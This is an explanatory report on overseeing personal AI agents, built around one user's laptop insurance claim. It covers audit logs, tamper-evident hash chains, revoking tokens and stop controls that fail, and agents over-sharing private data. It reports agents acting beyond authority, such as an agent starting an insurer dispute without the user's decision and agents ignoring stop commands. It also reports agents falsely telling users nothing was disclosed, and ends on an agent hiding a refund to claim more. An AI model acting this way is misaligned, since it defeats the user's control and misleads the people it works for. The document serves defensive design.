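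The request to send the claim should show its arithmetic and sources: $1,400 from the receipt, minus $200 from the refund notice, minus the $500 deductible in the policy. If the agent has missed the refund, that line should read "No refund found", followed by the searches it tried. Ana then has a reason to consider whether she received one, which she wouldn't have if the screen showed only $900. She may still have forgotten the refund and approve the wrong amount.

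In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, if Ana refuses to let the agent email a document to the repair shop, it may offer to upload the document instead. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. If Ana quickly approves ten weekly messages to the insurer, she may trust the agent with them, or she may have stopped reading them.

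Approval requests don't catch an impostor who gets the agent to tell Ana that she must send the tax return herself, because the agent is only giving advice and doesn't need her approval for that. Whenever someone requests her documents, the agent should show her the full original message and the sender's address beside its own advice. She may notice that the repair shop has never written from that address before.

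## How can a user see what the agent did and take its access back?

Suppose Ana's insurer tells her she claimed $900, but she remembers approving a letter for $700. The agent may have changed the letter after she approved it, Ana may have misread the screen, or the insurer may have made a mistake. To find out, she needs an audit log, which records what the agent read and did, when, and under whose authority.

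### What the log must contain

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends linking each action to the request that started it, the permission and policy behind it, and the data the agent touched. For the step in which Ana's agent sends the claim letter, the log could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 12 January, 09:02. Ana: "Claim for my laptop. Take off any refund." | Did Ana ask for this? |
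| Items read | Receipt ($1,400), refund notice ($200), insurer's email with the claim number, policy PDF ($500 deductible). Searches: "laptop", "refund" | Did the agent miss anything? |
| Approval | 18:41. Ana approved the letter on her phone. Fingerprint of the letter shown: 7c1e | Which version did she approve? |
| Action | 18:42. Sent the letter to the insurer's claims address, asking for $700. Full text and attachments saved. Fingerprint of the letter sent: 7c1e | What exactly went out? |
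| Permission | Gmail scope gmail.send, limited by the policy gate to the claims address until 31 January | Was the agent allowed to send it? |
| Who acted | Claims agent 02, on behalf of Ana | Was it Ana or the agent? |
| Result | Gmail accepted the message and returned its ID | Did the action succeed? |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the letter. If anyone changes a word or a figure, the code changes too. Here the two codes match, so the agent sent the letter that Ana approved. The list of items read would matter more if the agent had claimed $900. If the refund notice were missing from the list, Ana would know the agent had never opened it, and the searches might show why.

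Many logs record an action but leave out its details. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether a log includes an action, from fidelity, whether it keeps enough detail to reconstruct the action. The entry "Sent an email to the insurer" covers the action but doesn't show whether the agent asked for $700 or $900. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in AIMS, a draft internet standard that builds on OAuth. Its seven minimum log fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum without showing that an agent had sent Ana's claim to an impostor.

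*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also record the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how the information it found influenced its decisions. This could help an engineer work out why an agent missed a refund. However, the reasoning is weaker evidence of what the agent did than a record of its actions, because the model writes the reasoning itself.

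### Who keeps the log

An agent's account of its actions is weak evidence, as Muse's mistaken answer to Jason Aten shows. The model writes a plausible answer from whatever is still in its context, and compaction may have removed the relevant part. Ordinary software, such as the policy gate, should therefore log each tool call as it happens.

The agent must not be able to change the log either. Surapani and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. One protection they describe is to chain the entries together, so that each entry's code depends on the code before it:

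cₙ = H(fₙ, cₙ₋₁)

Here fₙ is the fingerprint of entry n, and H is the function that calculates the codes. Anyone who alters the fifth entry has to recalculate every code from that entry on. A provider that controls the whole log could do this, so *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends checking the chain against a code that another party holds.

A chain can reveal changes to existing entries, but not an action that the software never recorded. To test whether a log is complete, someone has to compare it with a record that the agent doesn't write, such as one kept by Ana's mail service or bank.

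| Log kept by | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's provider | Ana's instruction, the items read, her approval and the letter | Actions that bypassed the provider's logging |
| The mail service | The letter as sent, its recipient and the time | What Ana asked for or approved |
| The bank | The payee, amount and time of a payment | Why the agent made the payment |

The provider's log is the most complete, but the provider has an interest in the outcome if its own product made the mistake. Google has less at stake in whether the claim was correct, but an agent with permission to delete mail could remove the letter from Ana's Sent folder. To answer the insurer, Ana would want both the approval from the provider's log and the letter from Gmail.

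### Telling the agent from the user

Services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. Such a log is less useful to Ana because it doesn't show whether she or her agent made a request.

South recommends access tokens that identify both the user and the agent. In a common token format, the "sub" (subject) field identifies the person who delegated the authority, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent using it. Ana's token would contain her identifier in "sub" and "claims agent 02" in "act". Gmail could then record that the agent sent the letter on her behalf.

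If the agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, the log has to record that too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log entry that records which agent handed over the task, which agent received it, the larger task it belongs to, the scopes used and the outcome. If a sub-agent misread the deductible in Ana's policy, such entries would help trace the mistake to that sub-agent.

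When a user shares login credentials with an agent, the service's logs record the agent's actions as the user's. If the agent logs in to the insurer's website with Ana's password, the insurer's log shows only that Ana filed a claim. If she later says the agent entered the $900 figure, neither she nor the insurer can use that log to show whether that's true.

A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would partly solve this. South explains that it adds a cryptographic signature to an agent's web requests, which identifies the platform running the agent. The insurer could then tell that a request came through Muse, for example, but could not tell from the signature what Ana had authorised.

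### What a "disconnect" button leaves running

Revocation means ending access that the user has granted. Suppose Ana no longer trusts her agent and presses "disconnect" next to Gmail. This should stop the agent from using the Gmail connector, but she may need to take other steps.

| What Ana wants to end | What disconnecting Gmail does | What she may still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The current task | Stops new Gmail requests once the tokens no longer work | Stop the task and cancel anything scheduled |
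| Access and refresh tokens | Should end the refresh token, but an access token may work until it expires | Remove the agent in her Google account |
| Sub-agents | Cuts them off only if the cancellation reaches their tokens | Disconnect them separately |
| Access through shared passwords | Nothing | End open sessions and change the passwords |
| Copies, memories and summaries | Depends on the product | Delete them separately |

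### Stopping a task

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls in six open-source toolkits for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, some actions still took effect after the toolkit reported that the run was cancelled. For example, a toolkit could stop waiting for a tool without stopping the tool itself. Three reported that an action had timed out, but the action went through afterwards.

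Pausing for approval had a similar weakness. In all five toolkits that could ask before an action, another action from the same step could go ahead while the agent waited. If Ana's agent asked whether to send the claim and wrote to the repair shop in the same step, refusing the claim wouldn't stop the message to the shop. When Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, and none of the 331 scheduled for later steps did.

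When language models planned the steps, the problem appeared in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a more realistic benchmark, the models tended to make changes one at a time, which avoids the problem. Khan did not test hosted products such as Muse, whose stop controls may work better. Khan's fix is a gate outside the toolkit that every action must pass. In the tests, it blocked all the failures and added about a millisecond to each action. No such gate enforced the stop commands that Summer Yue typed.

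Work can also continue outside the agent's own software. Suppose the agent schedules a letter for Monday and Ana stops the task on Sunday. Even if the agent shuts down and Google cancels its token, the letter may still go out because the mail service has already accepted it. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose that each service block further work under the cancelled permission and account for what it has already accepted.

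In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action went ahead after the task was cancelled, and also after the permission was withdrawn centrally. Only a block at the receiving service stopped it. The tests did not involve real mail services or banks. Zhu and Wang's system reports whether the work has ended, is still active, or is in an unknown state. A stop button could report the same three states, so that a user wouldn't mistake a missing reply for a successful stop.

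### Ending the tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), known as RFC 7009, sets out the standard way to cancel a token. The agent's app sends a request to the authorisation server, which issues the tokens. Servers that follow the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but for access tokens this is only recommended.

How quickly access ends depends on the kind of token. If the mail service looks up an access token with the authorisation server at every request, it can reject the token as soon as the server cancels it. Other tokens contain everything the service needs to check them without contacting the server, so they can work until they expire. If the agent gets a one-hour token of this kind at 10:00 and Ana disconnects it at 10:10, it may be able to read her mail for another 50 minutes. After 11:00 it can't get a new token, because the refresh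 token no longer works.

The app's request to revoke the token can fail because the authorisation server is temporarily unavailable, in which case Lodderstedt and colleagues require the app to assume that the token still exists. A button that only deleted the app's copy of the token would also leave the permission in place at Google. Ana should therefore remove the agent in her Google account as well, particularly if she doubts that the app will send the request.

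### Cutting off sub-agents

South calls revoking access in chains of agents a largely unsolved problem. Some token formats let an agent make a more limited copy of its token for a sub-agent without contacting the service that issued the original. If Ana later cancels the first agent's access, there may be no immediate way to cancel the copies.

Cutting off every sub-agent can also go too far. Suppose Ana's claims agent and her tax agent both use the same sub-agent to read PDFs. If she dismisses the claims agent, the sub-agent should lose the access it received for the claim but keep what it needs for her taxes. *VERA* (2026) defines the authority that should end as

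reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the network of delegations, e is the link that Ana withdraws, and "reach" means everything that still traces back to a valid source of authority. Under the formula, anything that depended on the withdrawn link is removed unless it has another route to a valid source. Shutting off everything below the claims agent would interrupt the tax work, and a system that checks only its own agents could miss sub-agents run by other companies.

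*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts under which withdrawing an agent's authority also invalidates its sub-agents' credentials. Such terms could settle whether a sub-agent still had authority, but a service that doesn't learn of the withdrawal may still accept the sub-agent's token.

### Changing shared passwords

Disconnecting Gmail doesn't affect the agent's login at the insurer's website. As Xcelcor noted, a dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears its cookies. Changing the password may not end that session, because some websites keep existing sessions open. Ana should clear the cookies in the agent's browser, change the password and sign out all devices if the website offers that option. She should also remove the old login from any password manager the agent can use.

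If the agent can read Ana's mail, she should disconnect the mailbox first and wait for the access token to expire, because an agent that can still open password-reset emails could get back into the account.

### Deleting what the agent kept

Disconnecting Gmail may not delete the copies the agent has already made. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that a cleanup after a security incident cover summaries, search indexes, saved plans, permissions and shared files as well as the original memory. For example, deleting a false address for claims from the agent's memory would not help much if the same address remained in a plan for next week's letter.

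The survey also recommends isolating the affected data and recording where it came from before deleting it. Ana should similarly save the log before she deletes the agent, because she may need it to show what went wrong.

Products differ in what they delete when a user disconnects an app or service. Disconnecting an app from Meta's AI glasses also removes the associated data from Meta AI, according to Meta's *How to disconnect apps from AI glasses*. Meta does not promise this in its announcement of Muse, where disconnecting a service and telling the agent to forget something are separate controls.

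The table's controls for dots come from OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* and two Engadget articles, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* and *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. The controls for Muse come from Meta's announcement.

| Control | OpenAI's dots | Meta's Muse |
|---|---|---|
| See its work | Users can watch the dot's computer. OpenAI announced a view of current, monitored and finished work in December 2026 | A "complete audit trail" of what Muse has done and plans to do |
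| Stop it | Users can pause the dot. The new view will also let them stop tasks | The announcement describes no separate stop button |
| Limit or end access | Users manage permissions in ChatGPT's app controls | Users can change a service's access or disconnect it at any time |
| Delete memories | Users can't delete individual memories. They have to delete the whole dot to clear its retained context | Users can tell Muse to forget specific things |

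Deleting a dot doesn't delete any chats, files and memories that ChatGPT saved separately. Users can ask a dot not to use something they told it, but this doesn't delete the information. Muse offers finer control, although Meta's announcement doesn't explain whether "forget" also removes summaries or files based on the forgotten information.

The announcement also doesn't list the fields in Muse's audit trail or specify how long Meta keeps it. For dots, a list of finished tasks would help Ana notice an unexpected letter, but she would need the letter's text and a record of the approval to settle a dispute about $200.

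### What revocation can't undo

None of these controls can recall a letter that the insurer has received. If the agent claimed $900 and Ana disconnects it an hour later, the insurer still has the $900 claim and any documents the agent attached. Cancelling the agent's Google token doesn't notify the insurer that she wants to change anything.

Ana therefore has to write to the insurer herself. She should correct the amount, explain that the agent no longer acts for her, and ask whether it sent anything else. She should also cancel any payments or appointments she no longer wants. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends that the parties agree in advance how to treat what an agent did before its authority ended and anything it attempts afterwards. It suggests narrowing the agent's authority instead if stopping the agent completely would cause a serious loss. For example, Ana could let the agent keep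 reading the insurer's replies but not answer them.

### Expiry by default

People forget to disconnect apps, so an agent's access should end on its own unless the user extends it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes tokens that last about five minutes. The agent's software renews them automatically, but renewal fails once the user has withdrawn permission. If sub-agents can renew their tokens just before the token above them expires, each level adds to the delay, and access through three levels could last up to 15 minutes after the user withdraws permission. Checking tokens online at every use would end access sooner but slow each action slightly.

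Short-lived tokens require little effort from Ana, but an end date for the whole permission is more inconvenient. If the agent's access ends on 31 January and the insurer replies on 10 February, the agent won't see the reply, and Ana may miss a deadline for sending more documents. The agent could ask her to extend the permission, but each extension is another request that she may approve out of habit.

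Time limits also do little to stop a fast agent. Chris Boyd's agent sent more than 500 messages, and an agent might be able to send that many in five minutes. South suggests limiting the number of operations instead, which would limit the damage even if the user revokes access late.

Ana's claim could use both limits. Permission to send the claim letter would end after one letter. Permission to read the insurer's replies would last until the claim closes, with a review every month or two. The agent should warn her a few days before any permission expires and tell her what it could no longer do.

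### How long to keep the log, and who may read it

A detailed log of what the agent did is itself sensitive. Surapani and colleagues warn that it may contain the full task, the agent's reasoning and the personal data it retrieved, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse can connect to financial, health and smart-home apps as well as email. Its log could therefore combine information that no single service has. South adds that the identifiers that make an agent accountable can also let others track its user across services.

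A log can store less data and still be useful. The entry for Ana's receipt could contain the message's ID and fingerprint instead of its text, as long as she keeps the original. The full claim letter should stay in the log because its exact wording may matter. The log should never contain passwords or usable tokens.

The provider should keep the log for the claim until the insurer has paid and the deadline for disputing the decision has passed. That deadline depends on the country and the policy. For routine tasks with no lasting consequences, 90 days would probably give Ana enough time to notice a mistake. The provider could then delete the log's contents but keep the fingerprints, so that the chain of codes remains intact.

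Ana should be able to read and download the whole log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends separate views for other readers. An engineer investigating a fault may need detailed errors, and an auditor may need the permissions and software versions. Someone affected by an action should see only the part that concerns them. The insurer could see the entry for the letter it received, but not the searches of Ana's mailbox. If Ana's sister asked whether the agent had opened her messages, Ana could show her only the entries about those messages.

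The provider's employees should be able to open the log's contents only with Ana's permission or in response to a specific security incident. Meta's planned Confidential VM would shut Meta's employees out entirely, but the company might then be unable to help her work out how a mistake happened. The agent shouldn't have general access to the log either, because a hostile email could then cause it to send months of entries to a stranger.

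## How much of the user's record should reach the other party?

An agent working on Ana's claim will read far more than the insurer needs to see. Suppose the insurer asks when the shop refunded the $200, and Ana lets her agent open a bank statement to find out. The refund is on one line, dated 3 December. The same page shows her rent, a pharmacy, a donation and a transfer to her sister. The agent had good reason to read the page, but if it attaches the page to its reply, the insurer will see all of these transactions when it needed only the refund date.

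This is over-disclosure, which means giving the other party more of the user's information than the matter requires. Scopes and recipient lists don't prevent it, because they don't limit which facts go into the letter. Filtering the statement beforehand would help only if someone had known that the insurer would ask about the refund. A FIDES label that keeps the whole statement private would block the date along with the rent.

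Ana therefore needs to give the agent separate permission to share information, such as "You may tell the insurer the date and amount of the refund, for this claim."

### What makes a disclosure proper

Most research on this problem uses contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting. The same fact can therefore be fine to share in one setting and wrong in another. Ana's pharmacy payments may be relevant to her doctor, but her laptop insurer has no reason to see them.

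Five parameters describe a flow. The table applies them to the refund date and shows how changing any one could make the flow improper.

| Parameter | In Ana's reply | A change that could make it improper |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana, through her agent | The shop tells the insurer without asking her |
| Recipient | The insurer's claims department | The insurer's sales department |
| Subject | Ana | Her sister, whose transfer is on the same page |
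| Type of information | The date and amount of a refund | Pharmacy payments |
| Condition of transfer | Only for deciding this claim | For pricing her next policy as well |

Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) that a flow of information is appropriate if at least one norm allows it and none forbids it. The norms are those a society widely accepts, through custom or law, and don't include Ana's personal preferences. An agent that follows the theory perfectly could therefore still tell the insurer something she would rather keep private.

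### What agents pass on

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on 246 tasks in working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a site for software developers. Each task came with a chat, email or note that mixed the facts the agent needed with private ones it didn't. GPT-4o revealed a private fact in 36% of tasks, GPT-4o mini in 46% and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 10%. A prompt with privacy instructions and worked examples reduced these rates to 9%, 18% and 7%, but all three then completed slightly fewer tasks.

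Agents leaked most when they had to write at length. At least one of the models leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, 22 of the 42 that used a shop's contact form, and one of the 26 that added something to a wish list. A claim letter is most like the contact form. In an example that the researchers wrote for their automated judge, a customer seeking a refund for a faulty grill explains that the fault forced her church to cancel its fundraiser, which makes her letter more persuasive but also reveals her religion.

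A model's answers to questions about privacy are a poor guide to what it will share during a task. When asked whether it could share a private fact, GPT-4o answered correctly 91.5% of the time, but it kept such facts private in only 64% of its tasks. The two Llama models, however, did somewhat better on the tasks than on the questions.

Newer models leak too. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests involving a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list and similar apps. For each request, they listed what the agent's message had to include and leave out. On average, agents leaked something in 67.9% of cases and included everything necessary in 68.8%.

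These rates are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting leaks in ordinary use, because the researchers generated the requests with a search that favoured those on which other agents had leaked. Among the agents that did well on the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of the cases it attempted and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98%. A user who picks the agent that gets the most done may therefore pick one of those that leak most.

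Some leaks began with a vague request. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check her to-do list and send a colleague a status update with what remained. It sent all 12 items, including the plumber, the vet and the dry cleaner. A human assistant would probably have left out the personal errands, though the model arguably did as it was told.

### Checking each fact before it leaves

When Goel and Gurevych simply told three of the agents to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of attempted cases. The share of messages that included everything necessary rose from 63.2% to 86.3%.

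In *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a second model filters what the agent sends. The paper tests five agents on 389 tasks, using real email, chat and calendar software filled with invented data. The second model lets the agent read whatever it requests and records each information flow using the five parameters. Before the agent sends anything, the second model passes each fact, makes it more general or blocks it. For example, it could change "I was at the fertility clinic" to "I had an appointment". The paper tests three rules for making that decision.

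| Safeguard | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| A general instruction to respect privacy | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Check: does this identify someone other than the user? | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Check: does the task need this fact? | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Check: is this fact appropriate for this recipient and purpose? | 17.8% | 2.59 |

The last rule, contextual integrity, did best with all five agents. But it was only about two percentage points better than asking whether the task needs the fact, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking each fact at all. Even then, the agents leaked information in more than one task in six.

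The tasks came from *PrivacyLens* (2024), an earlier test in which neither larger models nor better prompts solved the problem. It covered only US norms and had each model perform just the final step of a task, whereas Wang and Zhang's agents had to find the information themselves.

A check on outgoing text misses some disclosures. *AgentTell* (2026) describes browser agents that revealed facts about users by what they clicked. Opening a help page for one subscription plan reveals which plan the user has, and choosing one congregation's registration page reveals her religion. If Ana's agent opened the insurer's page for customers in financial difficulty, the insurer could infer from the visit alone that she might be short of money. In 34.5% of 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent also wrongly told the user that it had disclosed no personal details.

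The recipient may also be an AI agent. In an example from *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), a model withheld all nine of a patient's personal details. When the researchers changed one sentence to describe the recipient as an AI agent, the model revealed all nine. One example doesn't show how common this is, but the same situation would arise often with insurers that use AI agents to answer claims.

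### Training the agent to leave things out

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to make the judgment themselves, using about 700 synthetic examples. Each example had a task, a set A of facts that the task required and a set D of facts that the model should withhold. The model first reasoned about each fact and then wrote its message, which earned the reward

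R = (required facts included ÷ |A|) − (restricted facts included ÷ |D|)

or −1 if it didn't follow the required format.

The researchers trained six small models. Mistral-7B improved the most, with the share of its messages that contained every required fact and no restricted one rising from 24.5% to 73.4%. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the share rose from 37.5% to 50.0%, although the model left out required facts slightly more often after training. The method also reduced leaks by up to 40% on PrivacyLens, whose scenarios were not part of the training.

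The formula counts every required fact equally, which is a drawback for claims like Ana's. Suppose her letter requires four facts (the claim number, the price, the refund and the deductible) and should omit two (her sister's divorce and a pharmacy payment). A letter that includes all four facts but also mentions the pharmacy payment scores 1 − ½ = 0.5. A letter that leaves out both private facts and the refund scores ¾ − 0 = 0.75. The second letter scores higher even though it overstates her claim by $200.

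### Choosing the facts before the conversation

A stricter design keeps the full record away from the agent that talks to the counterparty. In *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024), one model, the minimiser, receives the user's task and data and selects the facts the task needs. A second model receives only those facts and handles the conversation. The minimiser never receives the other party's messages, so they can't cause it to select more.

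The researchers tested this with 20 invented users and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. In some conversations, the other party asked for private facts and made up a reason for the agent to reveal them. In one, the other party claimed that aliens were invading and would attack unless the agent revealed everything.

| Model | Needed facts shared, ordinary questions: one agent → with minimiser | Private facts protected, manipulative questions: one agent → with minimiser |
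|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 98.9% → 88.7% | 45.2% → 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 74.1% → 65.5% | 37.6% → 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 79.6% → 78.9% | 31.4% → 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 87.1% → 83.2% | 34.8% → 90.9% |

The loss of usefulness ranged from under one percentage point with GPT-4 to about ten with Gemini Ultra. That is a modest loss in exchange for protection against manipulation, but when the counterparty asked ordinary questions, the minimiser only raised the share of private facts that Gemini Ultra protected from 94.4% to 97.2%. The answer key was also imperfect, because Gemini Ultra wrote it and the researchers then checked it by hand. It listed holiday preferences as appropriate to share with an employer in a job interview.

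The minimiser needs a precise description of the task. When the researchers described only the general area, such as health, rather than the specific errand, the share of private facts protected from ordinary questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the remaining challenges how to work out what data a plainly worded request requires. For example, a minimiser told only to "claim for my laptop" may leave out the refund.

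A filter applied to finished messages can do worse if it isn't given the purpose of the message. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove private details from finished messages without this information. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages containing all the necessary information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. Wang and Zhang's second model was given the user's instruction and hardly reduced helpfulness.

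If the insurer asks for something outside the selected facts, AirGapAgent can pass the request to Ana. If the insurer asked for the refund date, for example, she would see the question and approve that one additional fact, and the agent still wouldn't have the rest of the statement.

### People who never agreed to any of this

Ana can decide what the insurer learns about her, but not about her sister. The best evidence for the date of the leak may be a message she sent her sister that evening: "The dishwasher has flooded the kitchen and my laptop is dead." Her sister replied in the same thread with sympathy, then wrote about her own divorce. If the agent forwards the thread, the insurer also learns about the divorce, which Ana had no right to share.

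In one of Goel and Gurevych's tests, an agent responded to a request for a status update by sending a colleague confidential personnel information about three people who reported to the user. The disclosure might have hurt the user's standing at work, but the three employees had more to lose, and they had never dealt with the agent.

A blanket ban on sharing other people's information is too crude. Wang and Zhang tested three checks, and the one that looked only for details identifying someone else stopped the fewest leaks. Such a check would let through Ana's own pharmacy payments, and it might remove the name of the technician who signed the repair report, which the insurer may need. Lan and colleagues included the subject's consent among the conditions their models learned to follow, but a personal agent can't contact everyone who ever wrote to its user. Asking Ana's sister for permission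 would also tell her that software had read her message.

A workable default is for the agent to leave out other people's information unless the claim depends on it, and then to send only what the claim needs. The agent can quote Ana's sentence without the reply, or write "a relative" instead of a name. If the insurer insists on the whole thread, the agent should ask Ana before sending it, and she can ask her sister.

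### When the insurer is entitled to more

An insurer can't assess a claim using only the facts the policyholder wants to share. Ana owes her insurer a truthful claim, even if it includes facts she would rather leave out. An agent that treats every withheld fact as a success for privacy will eventually withhold something the insurer has a right to know.

People are also unreliable judges of what they have to disclose. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues asked eight people which facts various online forms needed, and counted a fact as necessary only if nobody disagreed. This produced 50 necessary facts, 460 unnecessary ones and 232 in doubt. When the researchers then applied existing rules, such as the American requirement to give a tax number for cash purchases over $10,000, the number of necessary facts rose to 87. An assistant that relied only on the raters would have missed many of the additions.

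Holding back evidence can hurt the user too. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) simulated negotiations with insurers, refund desks, landlords and others. The simulated counterparty would concede more when the agent shared evidence it recognised, such as a receipt. A simple program that shared harmless evidence, kept secrets and asked before exceeding its authority reached the right outcome without breaching a duty to its user in 92% of cases. Programs that never shared evidence or escalated a dispute did so in 13–15%, though they also bargained differently. When the careful program added one sentence stating the least its user would accept, it lost everything it had gained above that minimum. Ana's agent should therefore send the receipt without mentioning that she would settle for $500, although today's AI negotiators exploit such disclosures less than the simulated counterparty does.

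Ana might prefer to keep both the refund and her lowest acceptable offer private, but only the refund changes what the insurer owes her under the policy. Before leaving out a fact, an agent could therefore check whether it would change how much the insurer has to pay, if anything. If it would, leaving it out is concealment, even if the fact feels private.

The agent also has to be open about leaving something out. If it sends an insurer a bank statement with the other lines blacked out, the insurer can see that something was removed. Editing the statement to look complete would be forgery, even if every remaining line is true. Similarly, the agent can withhold a fact by saying "Ana would prefer not to answer that", but it would be lying if it made up an answer.

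Privacy tests don't always distinguish between withholding a fact and giving a false one. Bagdasarian and colleagues count a wrong answer as successful protection, which makes sense against a thief but not in an insurance claim. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) uses a better audit for a shopping agent, sorting its messages by whether they reveal the customer's real circumstances, invent false ones or do neither. A check on Ana's letters should likewise look for invented details as well as leaked ones.

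| What the agent could send | Does it affect what the policy owes? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The $200 refund | Yes | Disclose it |
| The bank statement showing the refund | Only one line does | Give the date, or visibly black out the rest |
| The least Ana would accept | No | Leave it out |
| That the dishwasher was running while she was out | Perhaps, depending on the policy | Ask Ana and show her the relevant clause |
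| Her sister's reply about the divorce | No | Leave it out |
| Three months of full statements, if the insurer asks | Unclear | Ask the insurer why it needs them, then ask Ana |

The last request, for bank statements, is the hardest to judge. It may be normal in a claim, but an insurer can also read the statements for reasons not to pay. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that contextual norms don't account for an opponent who probes for information to use against the user. The agent therefore can't decide whether to share the statements by judging whether the request sounds routine.

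The agent should ask Ana before giving the insurer any information that she hasn't agreed to share, that may count against her, that concerns someone else, or that the insurer may not be entitled to. It should show her the insurer's message, any policy clause that requires the information, and the exact extract it would send. She can then send the extract, send the whole document, ask the insurer for a reason, or decline.

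A policy gate should hold back any attachment that Ana hasn't approved. The 17 models in Liu's test accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2–23% of negotiations.

If Ana declines, the agent should tell the insurer that she declined and warn her that the insurer may pay less or nothing. If she tells the agent to leave out the refund and claim $900, it should refuse to send the letter.

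## What can go wrong when an agent presses an insurance claim?

Most people who want an agent to press an insurance claim are owed money and don't have time to fight for it. When Nadine Friedman's nine-year-old son had surgery on a painful ear, her insurer, Aetna, called the operation cosmetic and left her with a $27,000 bill. She appealed to Aetna and lost. She then asked New York State for an external review, in which an outside organisation decides whether the insurer was right, and won after months of work. She said she managed it only because she had a flexible job and time to document everything, Pulliam reports in *New York mom faced a $27K bill*.

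Pulliam reports that in 2023 Aetna denied 22% of in-network claims under plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where Americans buy their own health insurance, against an average of about 20%. Few people do what Friedman did. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that customers on the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denials that year, and that insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. Out of 1,000 claims, insurers denied about 200 and customers appealed fewer than two. Insurers might not have reversed the other denials as often, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Household claims like Ana's may also follow a different pattern from health claims.

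Counterforce Health and Claimable offer AI tools for such appeals. The user supplies the denial letter and details of the treatment, and the tool drafts a reply that answers the insurer's stated reason with medical research and the terms of the policy. Both companies have advertised high success rates, but these figures are their own and don't show how the same customers would have done with a letter they wrote themselves.

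Meta entered the market for agents that handle insurance claims on 12 October 2026. Its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presents two new models for personal and professional tasks. PYMNTS's *Meta Sends Its AI Agent After Denied Insurance Claims* reports that Meta listed help with an insurance claim among the uses, and that Muse Wonder would soon power more of the Muse agent, starting with paying subscribers.

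An agent with access to a user's mailbox can send a claim letter, read the insurer's answer and write back, so it can repeat a misunderstanding over several messages before the user notices. A drafting tool leaves the user to read and send each letter herself.

### The fight with Lemonade

An OpenClaw user described a similar case on X in early 2026. According to the post, the agent misinterpreted the user's reply and accidentally started a dispute with Lemonade, an American insurer that automates much of its claims work. After the agent's email, Lemonade began to reinvestigate the claim instead of rejecting it immediately, which pleased the user.

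The only evidence for this story is that user's own account. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary Li, mentions it without naming the insurer, but cites a blog from the payments company Privacy.com, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. Lemonade does not appear to have commented. It is also unclear from the post what the user had meant by the misread reply, or whether Lemonade eventually paid.

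Lemonade says it has never let AI reject a claim automatically and never will. If that is right, either an employee was about to refuse the claim or the user mistook a preliminary answer for a refusal.

Even if the story is true and the email helped, sending it was a permission failure, because the user hadn't decided to contest anything. The agent had misread a message as that decision. With a different misreading, it could have withdrawn the claim or accepted a poor offer, and nothing in its access would have prevented that. Lemonade had no reason to doubt that the email stated the customer's own position. A reopened investigation can also turn up reasons not to pay.

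A list of permitted recipients wouldn't have stopped the email, since the insurer was a legitimate recipient. The user needed to approve the reply itself. Li adds that it wasn't easy afterwards to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. A user whose agent had annoyed the insurer into a firm refusal would have had less reason to post about it, so the stories people share may underrepresent such failures.

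### Three false letters

Ana's agent could write to the right insurer with her approval and still get the facts wrong. The policy owes her $700 after the refund and the deductible. Her agent might send any of these letters instead:

- **The overlooked refund.** The agent's search misses the refund notice, and the letter asks for $900.
- **The hidden refund.** The agent finds the notice and leaves it out because that produces a larger payment. The letter again asks for $900.
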